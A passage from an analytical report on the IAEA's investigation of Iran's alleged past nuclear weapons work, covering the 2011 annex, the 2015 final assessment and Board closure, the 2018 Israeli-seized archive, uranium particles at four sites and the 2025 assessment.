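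The institute also reported that officials from several governments thought the source was unlikely to risk its credibility on a forgery. This is weak reassurance, because a government may pass on a forgery without knowing it, as happened with the Niger papers. Because of the retyping, outsiders could not examine the original paper, format or typing, which would also have suited a forger.

### How the neutron claim faded

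The Agency did not cite the document in the annex, but one Member State's claim there closely resembled it. Iran had reportedly begun a four-year programme around 2006 to validate a neutron source, partly using a non-nuclear substitute to avoid contamination. The two-page document also proposed a substitute for uranium. In older claims, one state said that Iran had worked on small capsules to hold the nuclear material, and another said that Iran might have tested how well such components produced neutrons. The capsules' design matched information that the Khan network had allegedly given Iran.

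Kelley complained that Amano had not mentioned the earlier doubts, and wrote that the Agency should have presented any new reasons it had found to believe the story. He was right, whoever wrote the document, because Board members who remembered The Times' story could not tell whether the annex relied on the same two pages, the fuller version or something else.

In September 2015 Iran told the Agency that it had done no practical or theoretical work on neutron sources driven by shock waves. But it confirmed research with plasma focus equipment, and the Agency visited the institution concerned on 9 October. The two-page document mentions such equipment at Shahid Beheshti University. Iran's confirmation is consistent with the document's background details but does not corroborate its account of the hot source. Anyone who followed Iranian physics might also have known about the machines.

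The Agency revealed in its final assessment that, even before the Road-map, it had judged one indicator of the manufacture of such sources to be "weaker than previously considered". It did not identify the indicator or explain what had changed. The word "manufacture" suggests that the indicator concerned the capsules, not the four-year programme.

The Agency then reached no conclusion on the neutron source. The overall assessment at the end of the report covers ten of the twelve areas but omits procurement and the neutron initiator. The Agency included three other areas just to say that it had received little or nothing new, so a lack of new information does not explain the omission. Perhaps its experts could not agree, or it no longer trusted the evidence enough to support a finding but could not prove it false. The Institute for Science and International Security later argued in *Neutron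 Source* that the nuclear archive shows Iran planned to use a source of the same type. That makes the technical content of the two pages more plausible but does not show that they date from 2007.

### How much evidence there was after 2003

More broadly, Kelley argued that the annex contained only three dated pieces of evidence for a revived programme: the modelling of 2008 and 2009, the scaled-down explosive experiments and the neutron source. He said the rest was undated or came from before 2004. He thought that two of the three could not be evaluated because they came only from "two Member States", and that the Agency's handling of the neutron claim cast doubt on both.

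His count was slightly low because he left out the two reports about 2005. The table lists the technical work in the annex that the Agency dated after 2003, and what became of each claim.

| Alleged work | Date | Source | Outcome in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down hemispherical explosive experiments, for non-nuclear purposes | After 2003 | Two states | No separate finding |
| Plans for a databank and a calculation centre | 2005 | One state | No separate finding |
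| Request to a university about a compressed uranium sphere | 2005 | One state | No separate finding |
| Validation of a neutron source | From about 2006 | One state | No finding |
| Modelling of a bomb's core and yield | 2008–2009 | Two states | Upheld as part of a wider finding on modelling |

The two extra items strengthen the Agency's case a little. Both concern calculations, which makes the later modelling less surprising, and they came from different governments, though those governments may have relied on the same source. Neither item supports the claim about the neutron source.

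The list would also be short if Iran had kept only a few people working on parts of the problem. Kelley did not rule this out, and wrote that he suspected Iran might still have a weapons programme. He wanted current, solid evidence before anyone went to war over it. In 2015 the Agency claimed only that some activities had taken place after 2003 but "were not part of a coordinated effort", and it found no credible sign of any after 2009. Kelley still objected that the Agency had offered no new evidence for some of its most provocative claims, according to LobeLog's *The Case of David Albright’s Missing Objectivity*. The Agency said it had received more information on modelling, but it described only the 2009 project on equations of state, in a single sentence.

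## The final assessment of December 2015

Iran gave most of its answers to the annex in about two months of 2015, on a timetable tied to the nuclear deal. The Agency had already spent more than three years trying to get them.

### From the failed talks to the Road-map

In the ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013, Iran and the IAEA tried to agree on a document called the "structured approach", which would have set rules for the whole investigation. According to the IAEA, they reached a deadlock and gave up on the document in October 2013.

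The Framework for Cooperation was more modest. Amano signed it in Tehran that November with Ali Akbar Salehi, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Under it, the two sides would agree on a few practical steps at a time. The IAEA's *Joint Statement on a Framework for Cooperation* (2013) listed the first six, none of which concerned weapons. For example, Iran was to let inspectors into the Gchine uranium mine and explain its plans for new reactors. In February 2014 the two sides agreed on seven more. According to Nuclear Engineering International, one of these required Iran to explain why it needed exploding bridgewire detonators. In May the IAEA (2014) published a third list of five steps, including discussions of large explosive experiments and of Iranian papers on neutron calculations.

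Only three of the eighteen steps dealt with suspected weapons work. Iran completed the other fifteen by the end of 2014. By July 2015 it had also completed the step on detonators and had begun discussing the other two topics. Starting with the easier questions kept the two sides talking, but after 20 months they had covered only a small part of the annex.

Under the Road-map of 14 July 2015, Iran would send written explanations by 15 August, and the Agency would reply with questions by 15 September. The two sides would then meet in Tehran and finish all the work by 15 October. Amano would report to the Board by 15 December, and Iran would then submit its own written assessment of his report. Two separate arrangements, one for Parchin, contained the details. The Agency did not attach these arrangements to the published text.

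Both sides kept to the schedule. Iran sent its explanations on 15 August, and the Agency sent its questions on 8 September, a week early. Their experts met in Iran on seven days between 15 September and 14 October. On five other days, Agency staff visited places that interested them. The two sides held a final meeting in Vienna on 24 November, and Amano issued his report on 2 December.

### Questions without the sources

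The Agency arranged its questions under the annex's twelve headings. It began each section with "indicators", specific points from the annex that might be signs of weapons work. It then reviewed what it had learned since November 2011, considered whether this affected the indicators, and ended with its questions.

The Agency could ask Iran about an indicator without showing it the document the indicator came from. This partly solved a problem that had blocked the investigation in 2008, when Iran would not discuss the documents in detail without copies. For example, the Agency could ask whether Iran had enquired about buying a certain high-speed camera, without explaining how it knew. Iran confirmed the enquiry, but said the camera was for a conventional purpose and was never bought.

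Such questions let a country answer an allegation but not examine the evidence for it. If someone had invented a document about a secret experiment, Iran could only deny the experiment, and a true denial would look the same as a false one. Interviews with the people involved might have helped, because inspectors can compare several accounts without revealing what prompted their questions. But Iran did not let the Agency interview key personnel, as Heinonen noted in the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program*.

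### The twelve areas compared

The table compares the claims in the annex with the Agency's findings four years later.

| Area | Claim in 2011 | New by December 2015 | Finding in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Management structure | Bodies with military ties ran the work | Iran confirmed much of the information on these bodies | A structure "suitable for the coordination" of relevant work existed before the end of 2003 |
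| 2. Procurement | Attempts to buy useful equipment, some through cover companies | Iran repeated earlier answers | None |
| 3. Nuclear material | A possible secret source of uranium | A visit to the Gchine mine; a second look at laboratory figures | No sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted late |
| 4. Nuclear components | Design information from the Khan network; preparations for making metal parts | A denial by Iran | No sign of work "directly traced" to the network's information |
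| 5. Detonators | Fast detonators that could fire together | Iran's accounts of accidents and oil industry needs | "Characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", but growing civilian and conventional use |
| 6. Initiation of explosives | A hemispherical system, tested in 2003 | Iran's admission of conventional work; reports of small tests; a corrected location | Relevant to a nuclear device and to a few other uses |
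| 7. Hydrodynamic experiments | An explosives vessel at Parchin | A visit, samples and satellite images | The evidence "does not support Iran's statements" about the building |
| 8. Modelling | Studies of a bomb's core and yield in 2008–2009 | More reports from governments; an Iranian thesis | Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and in 2005–2009, incompletely |
| 9. Neutron initiator | Capsules, possible experiments and a four-year programme | A denial; a laboratory visit; one indicator downgraded | None |
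| 10. Conducting a test | Firing trials over long distances; a paper on test safety | Nothing | None |
| 11. Missile integration | A new payload for the Shahab 3 | Videos of three workshops and visits to two | The two workshops exist |
| 12. Firing system | A system to explode the payload in the air or on impact | Nothing | None |

Chin and Lincy (2015) complained in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that the Agency had merely repeated its old evidence for most of the twelve areas. They were right about procurement, test preparations and the firing system, on which the Agency had received no new information since 2011, but new information did affect its findings on uranium, multipoint initiation and Parchin.

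### Management and procurement

In the annex, the Agency had described a series of organisations linked to the Ministry of Defence. The first was the Physics Research Centre, which Iran founded in 1989 and said was for dealing with nuclear attacks and accidents. Later ones included the AMAD Plan and the "Orchid Office", which handled the plan's affairs. In August 2015 Iran gave the Agency information about several of the organisations. It denied that it had ever had a coordinated weapons programme, or that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had been part of one. But the Agency recorded that Iran had confirmed "a significant proportion" of the Agency's information about the organisations.

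Iran could confirm that an office existed without confirming what its staff did there. The Agency's finding on this area was also cautious, because a structure can be "suitable" for coordinating weapons work without being used for it. In its overall assessment, the Agency went further and concluded that the activities in Iran before the end of 2003 had taken place "as a coordinated effort", but it did not say what evidence justified this stronger statement. Most of the annex's detail about the AMAD Plan had come from the alleged studies documentation, so the conclusion probably depends heavily on those papers.

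Iran had an innocent explanation for some of its disguised purchases, because sanctions made it hard for its atomic energy organisation to buy equipment openly. The Agency's information indicated that most of the disguised purchases were for the nuclear fuel cycle, but the Agency also had signs that Iran had bought or tried to buy items useful for a bomb. When the Agency asked about high-speed switches, which can fire detonators, Iran again denied that a particular company had tried to acquire them. The Agency had no information on such attempts after 2007.

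### Uranium and metal parts

The Agency resolved the largest question about nuclear material in Iran's favour. Inspectors visited the Gchine mine in 2014 and found the work there consistent with what Iran had declared. Any substantial output from the mine came too late for the AMAD Plan to use.

The final assessment also addressed a smaller question about uranium metal. Member States had reported that the AMAD Plan had kilograms of natural uranium metal available, although it did not use them. In August 2011, inspectors had measured metal and waste from earlier conversion experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran and found 19.8 kilograms less than the operator had declared, a gap of about 7 per cent. The Agency discussed the report and the gap in the same paragraph, which suggests that it had considered whether the laboratory was the source of the AMAD Plan's metal.

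Kelley argued in *IAEA*, an article for LobeLog, that no uranium had been missing. He attributed the gap to a change in how the Agency measured mixed waste in drums, and noted that its threshold for concern about natural uranium is 10,000 kilograms. He also accused the Agency of failing to report in 2011 that the material had been under its own seal for years. The IAEA (2011) did report this, but only in a footnote, which dates the seal to 2003.

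The seal should have prevented anyone from removing uranium unnoticed after 2003. Some could have gone missing earlier, for example if Iran had overstated the amount in its declaration to hide metal it had used elsewhere. When the Agency attributed the gap to measurement uncertainty in 2014, it did not publicly mention a change of method. The Agency concluded that any material the AMAD Plan may have had would also have fallen within such uncertainties. The AMAD Plan could therefore have had a few kilograms, far too little to enrich for a bomb but perhaps enough for a small explosive test.

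The Agency was concerned about components partly because a member of the Khan network had told it in 2007 that Iran had received design information for a nuclear device. The Agency feared that this information was more advanced than the designs the network had given Libya. One Member State also reported that Iran had done preparatory work, without using nuclear material, for making uranium parts. In September 2015 Iran told the Agency that it had done no metalwork specifically for nuclear devices, but it would not discuss similar work for other purposes.

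The Agency found no indications of activities that it could trace directly to the uranium metal document or the network's design information. This weakened one link in its earlier case but did not settle whether Iran had prepared to make metal parts. In 2011 the Agency had alleged that Iran was working on its own design, which would not necessarily be traceable to the network's papers.

### Test preparations and the firing system

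The claim about a nuclear test came from the government that had supplied the alleged studies documentation. That government had reported that Iran tested whether its detonator firing equipment would work over a long distance, with the device down a deep shaft. The documentation also included a Farsi paper on safety and logistics arrangements for a nuclear test. Another state had told the Agency that these arrangements resembled those for real nuclear tests, but the Agency did not repeat this comparison in 2015.

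Kelley called the claim about long-distance firing "preposterous". He explained that engineers put the high-voltage equipment as close to the device as possible and send only a trigger signal from far away. He suspected that the Agency had taken the idea from a 2015 diagram in The New York Times. The claim was already in the annex, so he cannot be right about its source, but his technical objection is serious. Perhaps the Agency had described an ordinary trigger test badly, or whoever supplied the information had misunderstood the work. The final assessment did not address either possibility.

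On the firing system, the Agency repeated that the documents described several ways to keep the payload safe until it reached the target and then detonate it. It left out its 2011 conclusion that experts had ruled out every non-nuclear payload that might be set to explode in the air. That conclusion had been one of its strongest arguments, and the Agency did not say whether it still accepted it.

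### What the Agency concluded

The Agency assessed that "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" had taken place in Iran as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and that some had taken place afterwards. It concluded that none had gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain relevant skills and capabilities. It had no credible indications that any such activities had taken place after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with them.

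These conclusions are firmer than most of the findings in the table. Modelling is the only area in which the Agency stated directly that Iran had done work on a nuclear device. The Agency explained that it had also looked at the nature, amount and coherence over time of all the information to understand "the whole picture". This is a reasonable way to assess a case that depends on how its parts fit together, but documents from a single supplier can be numerous and coherent too, and the Agency did not show how it had allowed for that.

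The wording was also easy to misrepresent. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that according to the Agency the research had taken place in Iran but not "by it", in remarks translated in Carmon, Savyon and Kafash's *The Prospects For JCPOA Implementation* (2015). The sentence on coordinated work does leave out who did it, but the Agency named Iran in its finding on modelling. The American delegate, Henry Ensher, overstated the findings when he told the Board that some weapons-related activities had continued "until at least 2009", according to The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015). The Agency had reported modelling up to 2009 and nothing credible after that.

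The Agency had no credible indications of the work after 2009, but the work could have continued. Heinonen thought that the Agency might have further information that had not passed its vetting, or that Iran might have become better at keeping secrets. Iran objected to the 2009 date because it implied that there had been credible indications before then.

In the final assessment, the Agency did not mention forgery, name a government that had supplied intelligence, or explain how it had tested what it received. Kelley found this silence especially disappointing because Agency staff had exposed forged documents in earlier cases. The Agency recalled that it had judged the annex's information "overall, credible" in 2011 and added that later information had contributed to that analysis. In the commentary *Iran’s Nuclear Aberration*, Jenkins (2015), a former British ambassador to the Agency, accepted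 that later information had probably increased the staff's confidence in the alleged studies documents. But he complained that the Agency had never accounted for the oddities in their form.

### The Board closes the file

The Board adopted its resolution on 15 December without a dissenting vote. The resolution, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), is named after the nuclear deal (the JCPOA). In it, the Board "notes" Amano's report without endorsing or rejecting its conclusions. The Board also notes that Iran and the Agency had carried out the Road-map on schedule, and that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item".

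The Board said it was closing the file because the process was complete. It did not find that Iran had answered the questions satisfactorily. It also decided to end its twelve resolutions on Iran from September 2003 to September 2012, but only once the Agency had verified that Iran had taken the first steps required by the nuclear deal.

Ensher told the Board that the resolution did not stop the Agency from investigating new concerns, including any about weapons work. This reservation became important in 2018. The Board also asked Amano to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern. On the same day, the Board released Amano's report to the public.

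### Finding or settlement

*IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2015) presented the report as a technical finding. Amano said it gave "clear answers" to whether Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear device and whether it was still doing so, though he acknowledged that the Agency could not reconstruct every detail. The second answer was less clear than he suggested, because the Agency could report only that it had no credible indications of current work.

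The Board's decision looks much more like a settlement. As part of the nuclear deal, the six powers had already agreed to propose a resolution aimed at closing the issue. Tasnim's *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear Case Forever* (2015) reported that Iran's ambassador Najafi told reporters in October, before the report existed, to expect such a resolution. AFP's *UN watchdog decides to close Iran nuclear bomb probe* (2015) reported that Iran had warned it would not carry out key parts of the deal unless the Board closed the file. Araghchi said the powers had to choose between the investigation and the deal. Tasnim's *Iran’s Views Included in Draft Resolution Submitted to IAEA* quoted an Iranian diplomat as saying that the resolution they proposed took account of Iran's views.

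Iran may have tried to influence the report too. According to Carmon and colleagues, Araghchi said a week before it came out that he had heard of "weak points" in it, had commented on them and was optimistic that the Agency would amend them. It is unclear whether the Agency changed anything, but the final text still included findings that Iran strongly rejected.

Iran set out its objections in a reply of 7 January 2016, which the Agency circulated as INFCIRC/893 (in French, *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente*, IAEA 2016). Iran quoted about a dozen passages that it considered favourable, including those on the mine, the uranium metal document and the absence of a chamber at Parchin. It left out the Agency's complaint that building work at Parchin had seriously undermined verification. Next to the finding that the green salt process was flawed, Iran commented that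 everything indicated the alleged studies documents were fakes.

Iran "categorically" rejected the claims of an organisational structure and a coordinated effort. It said that any research on dual-use technology had been for civilian or conventional military purposes, and that the NPT did not forbid such research. It wrote that the real coordinated effort was foreign, and named Operation Merlin, the CIA scheme to pass flawed weapon plans to Iran. It also treated the finding that it had not diverted nuclear material as proof that its programme had always been peaceful. This does not follow, because much of the alleged work needed no nuclear material. Despite these objections, Iran praised the experts on both sides and wrote that the Road-map had allowed for disagreement by letting it submit its own assessment.

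Some Iranians thought their government had conceded too much. Hossein Shariatmadari, editor of the newspaper Kayhan, wrote that the report was mostly "black" and feared that the United States would use it to justify restrictions long after the Board had closed the file. The speaker of parliament, Ali Larijani, was less worried. He told an Iranian news agency that the IAEA now said Iran had done some research, and that every member had a right to such research.

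Critics elsewhere thought Iran had got away with too little cooperation. In *Belfer Experts Comment on New IAEA report on Iran's nuclear program* (Allison, Bunn and colleagues, 2015), William Tobey wrote that the deal had given Iran "a pass" on fully declaring its past activities. He argued that without a full account, inspectors would find it harder to tell whether weapons work had resumed. INSS's *The IAEA Investigation into Iran's Nuclear Past*, by two Israeli analysts, blamed the six powers more than the Agency, for agreeing to a deal that required only a report. US secretary of state John Kerry replied to this kind of criticism that the deal's stronger inspections would leave the Agency better placed to pursue future concerns. Better access would help inspectors detect new work, but, as Tobey pointed out, it would not identify the people, equipment and records left over from the old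 work.

Other critics thought the Agency had spared the governments that supplied the intelligence. Kelley wrote that the report seemed designed partly to deflect criticism of the annex, because the Agency had corrected or dropped several claims without explaining how it had gone wrong. Porter made a similar complaint in his Truthout article, but he wrongly said that the Agency no longer mentioned Marivan or the foreign expert. Kelley still thought closing the file was reasonable, because the Agency had failed to substantiate its accusations in four years.

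Richard Nephew, a Columbia University researcher who was also part of the Belfer group, called the report neither a whitewash nor an exhaustive technical appraisal. He thought Iran might regret its limited cooperation. If Iran had helped the Agency show that its work never went beyond studies, it could have argued later that it did not know how to build a bomb. Instead, the United States and its partners would have to assume the worst, while governments that doubted the threat could cite the same report to argue that it was minimal.

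## The nuclear archive of 2018 and the inspections that followed

When the Board closed the case in 2015, the American delegate told it that the Agency could still investigate new concerns. One arose on 30 April 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israel had taken a large collection of nuclear files from Tehran. Outsiders could now compare the files with the 2011 annex, and inspectors had new places to look.

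### What Israel took and who has seen it

Israeli agents reportedly stole the files from a warehouse in a Tehran suburb in a night raid on 31 January 2018, according to NTI's *Iran Nuclear Archive* (2019). *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the haul included some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, including photographs and videos. Israeli officials estimated that this was about a fifth of the whole archive. NTI reported that they were confident the sample was representative because many of the documents gave an overview of the entire programme. Outsiders cannot check whether it was representative without seeing what the agents left behind.

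Arnold, Bunn and their four co-authors, all from Harvard's Belfer Center, went to Tel Aviv in January 2019 at Israel's invitation. Israeli intelligence briefed them for a full day and showed them samples. A commentary published by the Belfer Center called their report "a valuable fact check" on Netanyahu's claims, though members of the team acknowledged that the check was limited. In a day, experts can judge whether the papers they are shown make technical sense and match the government's description, but they cannot tell how the government chose those papers or whether someone has added to them.

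David Albright's institute has published much more from the archive, including documents and photographs of individual sites. Olli Heinonen, the Agency's former safeguards chief, co-wrote some of its reports. In an early report, the Institute for Science and International Security (2018) cautioned that some of the information was "still to be fully vetted". The Agency also has the entire archive, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. This presumably means everything that Israel took.

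### What the files add to the annex

The files support the annex's central claim, that Iran had an organised weapons project before the end of 2003, and they make the project look more ambitious. Netanyahu said the AMAD Plan aimed to build five nuclear weapons and prepare an underground test site, an account that Albright and colleagues repeat in their 2018 report on Parchin. Arnold and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of their report, concluded that senior officials had decided in the late 1990s to build weapons and test one underground. They also found that Iran had made more technical progress than outsiders had realised, and that it had received help from many foreign scientists and had access to several foreign weapon designs.

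The archive covers two areas where the Agency had little to report in 2015: preparations for a nuclear test, and the uranium metal parts of a weapon. It contains a contract for a secret tunnel complex at Parchin. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Key Missing Piece of the Amad Puzzle*, the Agency had not known that this site belonged to the AMAD Plan. The builders were supposed to finish the complex by 20 May 2003. They were late but making steady progress, and the files do not show whether they finished. The institute adds that, before Israel seized the archive, the Agency had only limited information on Iranian preparations to make uranium metal for weapons.

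FDD (2018) contrasts the archive's "stark aim" with the Agency's 2015 conclusion that the work never got past studies and acquiring some relevant skills. A decision to build five weapons does not contradict that conclusion, because a government can make such a decision and get no further than studies. A half-built tunnel complex for weapons work is harder to reconcile with it, because the work had moved into physical construction.

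The files are much less helpful on the years after 2003, where the annex was weakest. *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents* (Tobey and Bunn, 2019) lists as an open question what plan, if any, Iran had for nuclear weapons after the halt. The archive therefore does little to confirm or refute the claims about modelling in 2008 and 2009 and about a neutron source programme from 2006.

### The same supplier again

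Agreement between the archive and the five-page document on multipoint initiation proves little, because the archive came from Israel and Porter had suspected Israel of forging the document. Iran rejects the later material, as it rejected the earlier material. In March 2024 the Permanent Mission of Iran complained that the Agency was relying on "false and fabricated documents" from Israel.

Forging all 110,000 pages and files would be an enormous job, but someone with a genuine archive could have added a few forged pages to make it more damaging.

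Albright, Heinonen and colleagues argue that the archive is independent of earlier intelligence. The Agency had not known that the tunnel site was part of the AMAD Plan, and they infer that most Western intelligence agencies had not known either. If so, nobody could have compiled the archive just by recycling older intelligence. The inference is weak because governments do not tell the Agency everything they know. A forger could also have invented the site's connection to the plan.

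With the archive, analysts could also compare its letters with those in the alleged studies, which had not been possible in 2008, and check whether the Defence Ministry's letterheads, seals and security markings agreed. The Agency has not published such a comparison. Even a perfect match would not persuade someone who thought that Israel had produced both sets, so the Agency also needed evidence that did not come from any government.

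### The Agency's response

The IAEA (2018) responded publicly in a brief statement on 1 May 2018. It repeated the main conclusions of its final assessment and added that it evaluates all safeguards-relevant information available to it, but that it is not its practice to discuss such information publicly.

The IAEA's policy was to check information from governments by the procedure the Secretariat had described in 2014. Staff had better tools for this than in 2008. Iran had been provisionally applying the Additional Protocol again since January 2016, as part of the nuclear deal, so inspectors could demand access to places Iran had never declared.

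In 2019 the IAEA sent Iran questions about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities. The questions eventually covered four locations: Turquzabad, Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. The Agency says in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025) that it gave Iran detailed information on the reasons for its requests, which Iran denies. The Agency did not say in the report who had supplied the leads. Iran says it was Israel, whose prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had publicly named Turquzabad in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2018.

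The Agency's silence frustrated those who wanted it to use the archive. In August 2019, an FDD monograph urged the Agency to strengthen its investigation, publish comprehensive reports, and make Iran hand over the files that Israel had left behind. Inspectors had already taken samples at Turquzabad six months earlier.

### Four locations

The table shows the position as of February 2025, before the Agency's larger assessment that May. "Processed" uranium is uranium that people have chemically altered or enriched, unlike the uranium found naturally in soil.

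| Location | Suspected use | Samples | Iran's explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad, Tehran | Storage of nuclear material or contaminated equipment until 2018 | February 2019: several kinds of processed uranium | A yard for scrap and ordinary goods; sabotage | Unresolved |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999–2003 | August 2020: processed uranium | Extraction of sodium sulphate; sabotage | Unresolved |
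| Marivan, near Abadeh | Explosive tests and preparations for using neutron detectors | August 2020: processed uranium, including depleted uranium | A disused mine; disposal of old munitions | "No longer outstanding" since 2023 |
| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | Drilling and chemical processing of uranium metal | No uranium particles reported | Land cleared for a road | "No longer outstanding" since 2022 |

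Iran was already altering Turquzabad when inspectors arrived. From early November 2018, commercial satellite images showed someone scraping and landscaping the ground. Iran later said a tenant had done this at the landlord's request before returning the property.

The samples from Turquzabad contained processed natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236. This isotope is almost absent from ore and forms when uranium is inside a reactor. The Agency concluded that containers at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. It also concluded that Iran had dismantled some of the containers there and moved others away intact in 2018. Iran maintained that it had dismantled them all. It promised to say where the pieces had gone but had not done so by February 2025.

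The Agency believed that some of the containers had come from Varamin, where it thought Iran had milled uranium ore and converted it to oxide and, on a laboratory scale, to uranium tetrafluoride and uranium hexafluoride. The tetrafluoride is green salt, the product in the disputed flowsheet of the alleged studies. The Agency's finding shows that secret Iranian work on green salt was plausible, but not that the flowsheet was genuine, because the plant may have belonged to a different project. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the Agency's 2015 conclusion that it had no signs of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted.

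Iran said that Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate until 2004, when the business became uneconomic. It said it had altered only one building, whereas the Agency reported that most of the buildings were removed that year. When the Agency found no sodium sulphate, Iran's Permanent Mission replied that this did not prove there had been none. That is a fair point, similar to Porter's about the missing chemicals at Parchin, but it addressed only a minor part of the case, since Iran also had to account for the uranium. Iran had a better objection to the supposed link with Turquzabad, which was that the Agency had traced the containers with a single poor satellite image, although thousands of similar containers move around the country. The Agency says its samples support the link, but it acknowledges that the work at Varamin cannot explain the enriched and depleted particles at Turquzabad.

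At Marivan, where the annex had placed a large explosive experiment, the Agency thought Iran had tested shielding to protect neutron detectors from a blast. Inspectors went there in August 2020 but could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker. A separate support building was also gone, which Iran blamed on scavengers looking for iron. In 2023 Iran offered an explanation for the depleted uranium that the Agency considered possible. The Agency stopped pursuing the matter but did not change its view of what Iran had done at Marivan.

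Inspectors had the least to work with at Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had razed it in 2003 and 2004. The Agency judged that a new visit would have no value. Instead, in January 2022 it sent Iran its technical assessment that people at the site had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal and chemically processed the flakes at least twice. The Agency stopped pursuing this question too, because so much time had passed and Iran was supplying so little information. "No longer outstanding" therefore meant that the Agency saw no prospect of learning more, and Iran was wrong to treat the phrase as an acquittal.

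### Why the uranium particles mattered

Iran could call a document a forgery and leave the Agency to prove otherwise, but it could not do this with uranium that inspectors had collected themselves and sent for analysis. Someone had to explain how the uranium had got there, and Iran was in a better position than any other government to find out.

The particles also removed most of the legal dispute over the Agency's mandate, which had been about weapons work with no link to nuclear material. Uranium at a place Iran had never declared was such a link, whether or not anyone had meant it for a weapon. Iran now argued that it had no duty to answer questions based on fabricated documents. In September 2023 its Permanent Mission added that a few particles did not show that any quantity of nuclear material had been present. Particles can travel on clothing or machinery, which is partly why the Agency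 left open whether Turquzabad had stored uranium or only contaminated equipment, though such equipment must have picked up the uranium somewhere.

The samples had a further advantage, which was that they could have come back clean. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that inspectors had a one-in-two chance of finding processed uranium at a site where Iran had handled it, and a one-in-a-hundred chance at an ordinary industrial yard. Each positive result would then multiply the odds that a lead was right by 50, and three positive results out of three would multiply the odds that all the leads were right by:

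50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000

Taking Iran's sabotage theory into account greatly reduces that figure. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that a hostile intelligence service had scattered uranium at all three places. Three false leads would then all test positive about one time in a thousand, while three true leads would all test positive one time in eight. The three positive results would therefore raise the odds by a factor of only 125. That is still strong evidence, but the case now depends much more on how likely sabotage was than on how many sites tested positive.

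Sabotage is conceivable, since Israeli agents had burgled a warehouse in Tehran. But saboteurs would have needed several kinds of uranium, and it would be odd for them to leave particles at Turquzabad that do not fit the story of Varamin. In its own note, Iran mentions uranium enriched to as much as 18 per cent at Turquzabad and says that neither Iran nor the Agency can account for it. Iran was also slow to produce evidence. In 2023 it described sabotage only as a possibility, after saying it had exhausted its efforts to find another source. In June 2025 it said its security services had found "further clues". It had shown some of them to the Agency's safeguards chief on 28 May and offered to supply documents later.

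The particles were good evidence that Iran had used uranium it had not declared, but they could not show what Iran wanted it for, so the Agency still needed the documents.

### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's possible undeclared material, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. The Agency concluded that three of the locations, and possibly others, had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme carried out by Iran until the early 2000s", according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025).

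The Agency was most specific about the neutron source, on which it had reached no conclusion in 2015. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, it now assessed that in 2003 Iran had used the uranium flakes from Lavisan-Shian to make neutron sources driven by explosives, and that Iran had built some into scaled-down implosion systems and "explosively tested" them. This assessment supports the annex's claim that Iran might have experimented with such components, but not the claim of a four-year programme from 2006.

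The Agency believed the uranium for this work came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal made at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. In 2014 it had accepted that the discrepancy in the laboratory's uranium accounts was within measurement uncertainty. In March 2022 it verified the uranium again as Iran dissolved the metal and waste at another plant, and again found less than Iran had declared. By May 2024 it had concluded that measurement errors could not explain the shortfall in the laboratory's experiments of 1995 to 2000. Iran cited the 2014 finding and said the method the Agency was now using had large errors. It also pointed to the Agency's seal on the material, though the seal dated only from 2003.

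Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, who favour firm action against Iran, thought the assessment was too narrow. The Agency did not name the AMAD Plan, and it left out most of the roughly 15 other major sites that the archive describes. It had focused mainly on places where it could argue that Iran had used, or planned to use, undeclared nuclear material. It therefore reached no conclusion about much of the archive, including the plan for five weapons.

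Iran's Permanent Mission replied on 3 June, in a note the Agency circulated as INFCIRC/1297, that the main assessments were "entirely derived from the unsubstantiated documents and baseless claims" of Israel, a country it accused of sabotage and of assassinating Iranian scientists. The word "entirely" was wrong, because the Agency had its own samples from three of the locations. The objection has more force for Lavisan-Shian, where the Agency had no samples, and for photographs of supposed neutron detectors at Marivan. Iran also argued that the Board had settled these matters in 2015, but the Board had closed its consideration of the earlier investigation before inspectors found any of these particles.

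Iran also complained that the Agency had not raised the explosive neutron sources with it before the assessment. If so, that was unfair to Iran and deprived the Agency of an answer it could have checked. Iran weakened the complaint by also calling the claim about the uranium disc new, although the Agency says it sent Iran its assessment of the disc in January 2022.

The assessment also revealed that the Agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential Agency documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker. The Agency did not explain how Iran got them. A government that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers and its sites, so the breach weakened the Agency's best way of using intelligence without revealing the source.

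Iran has worried that information about its nuclear programme could leak from the Agency. After the United States offered up to $20 million for such information, Iran wrote to the Agency that the information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

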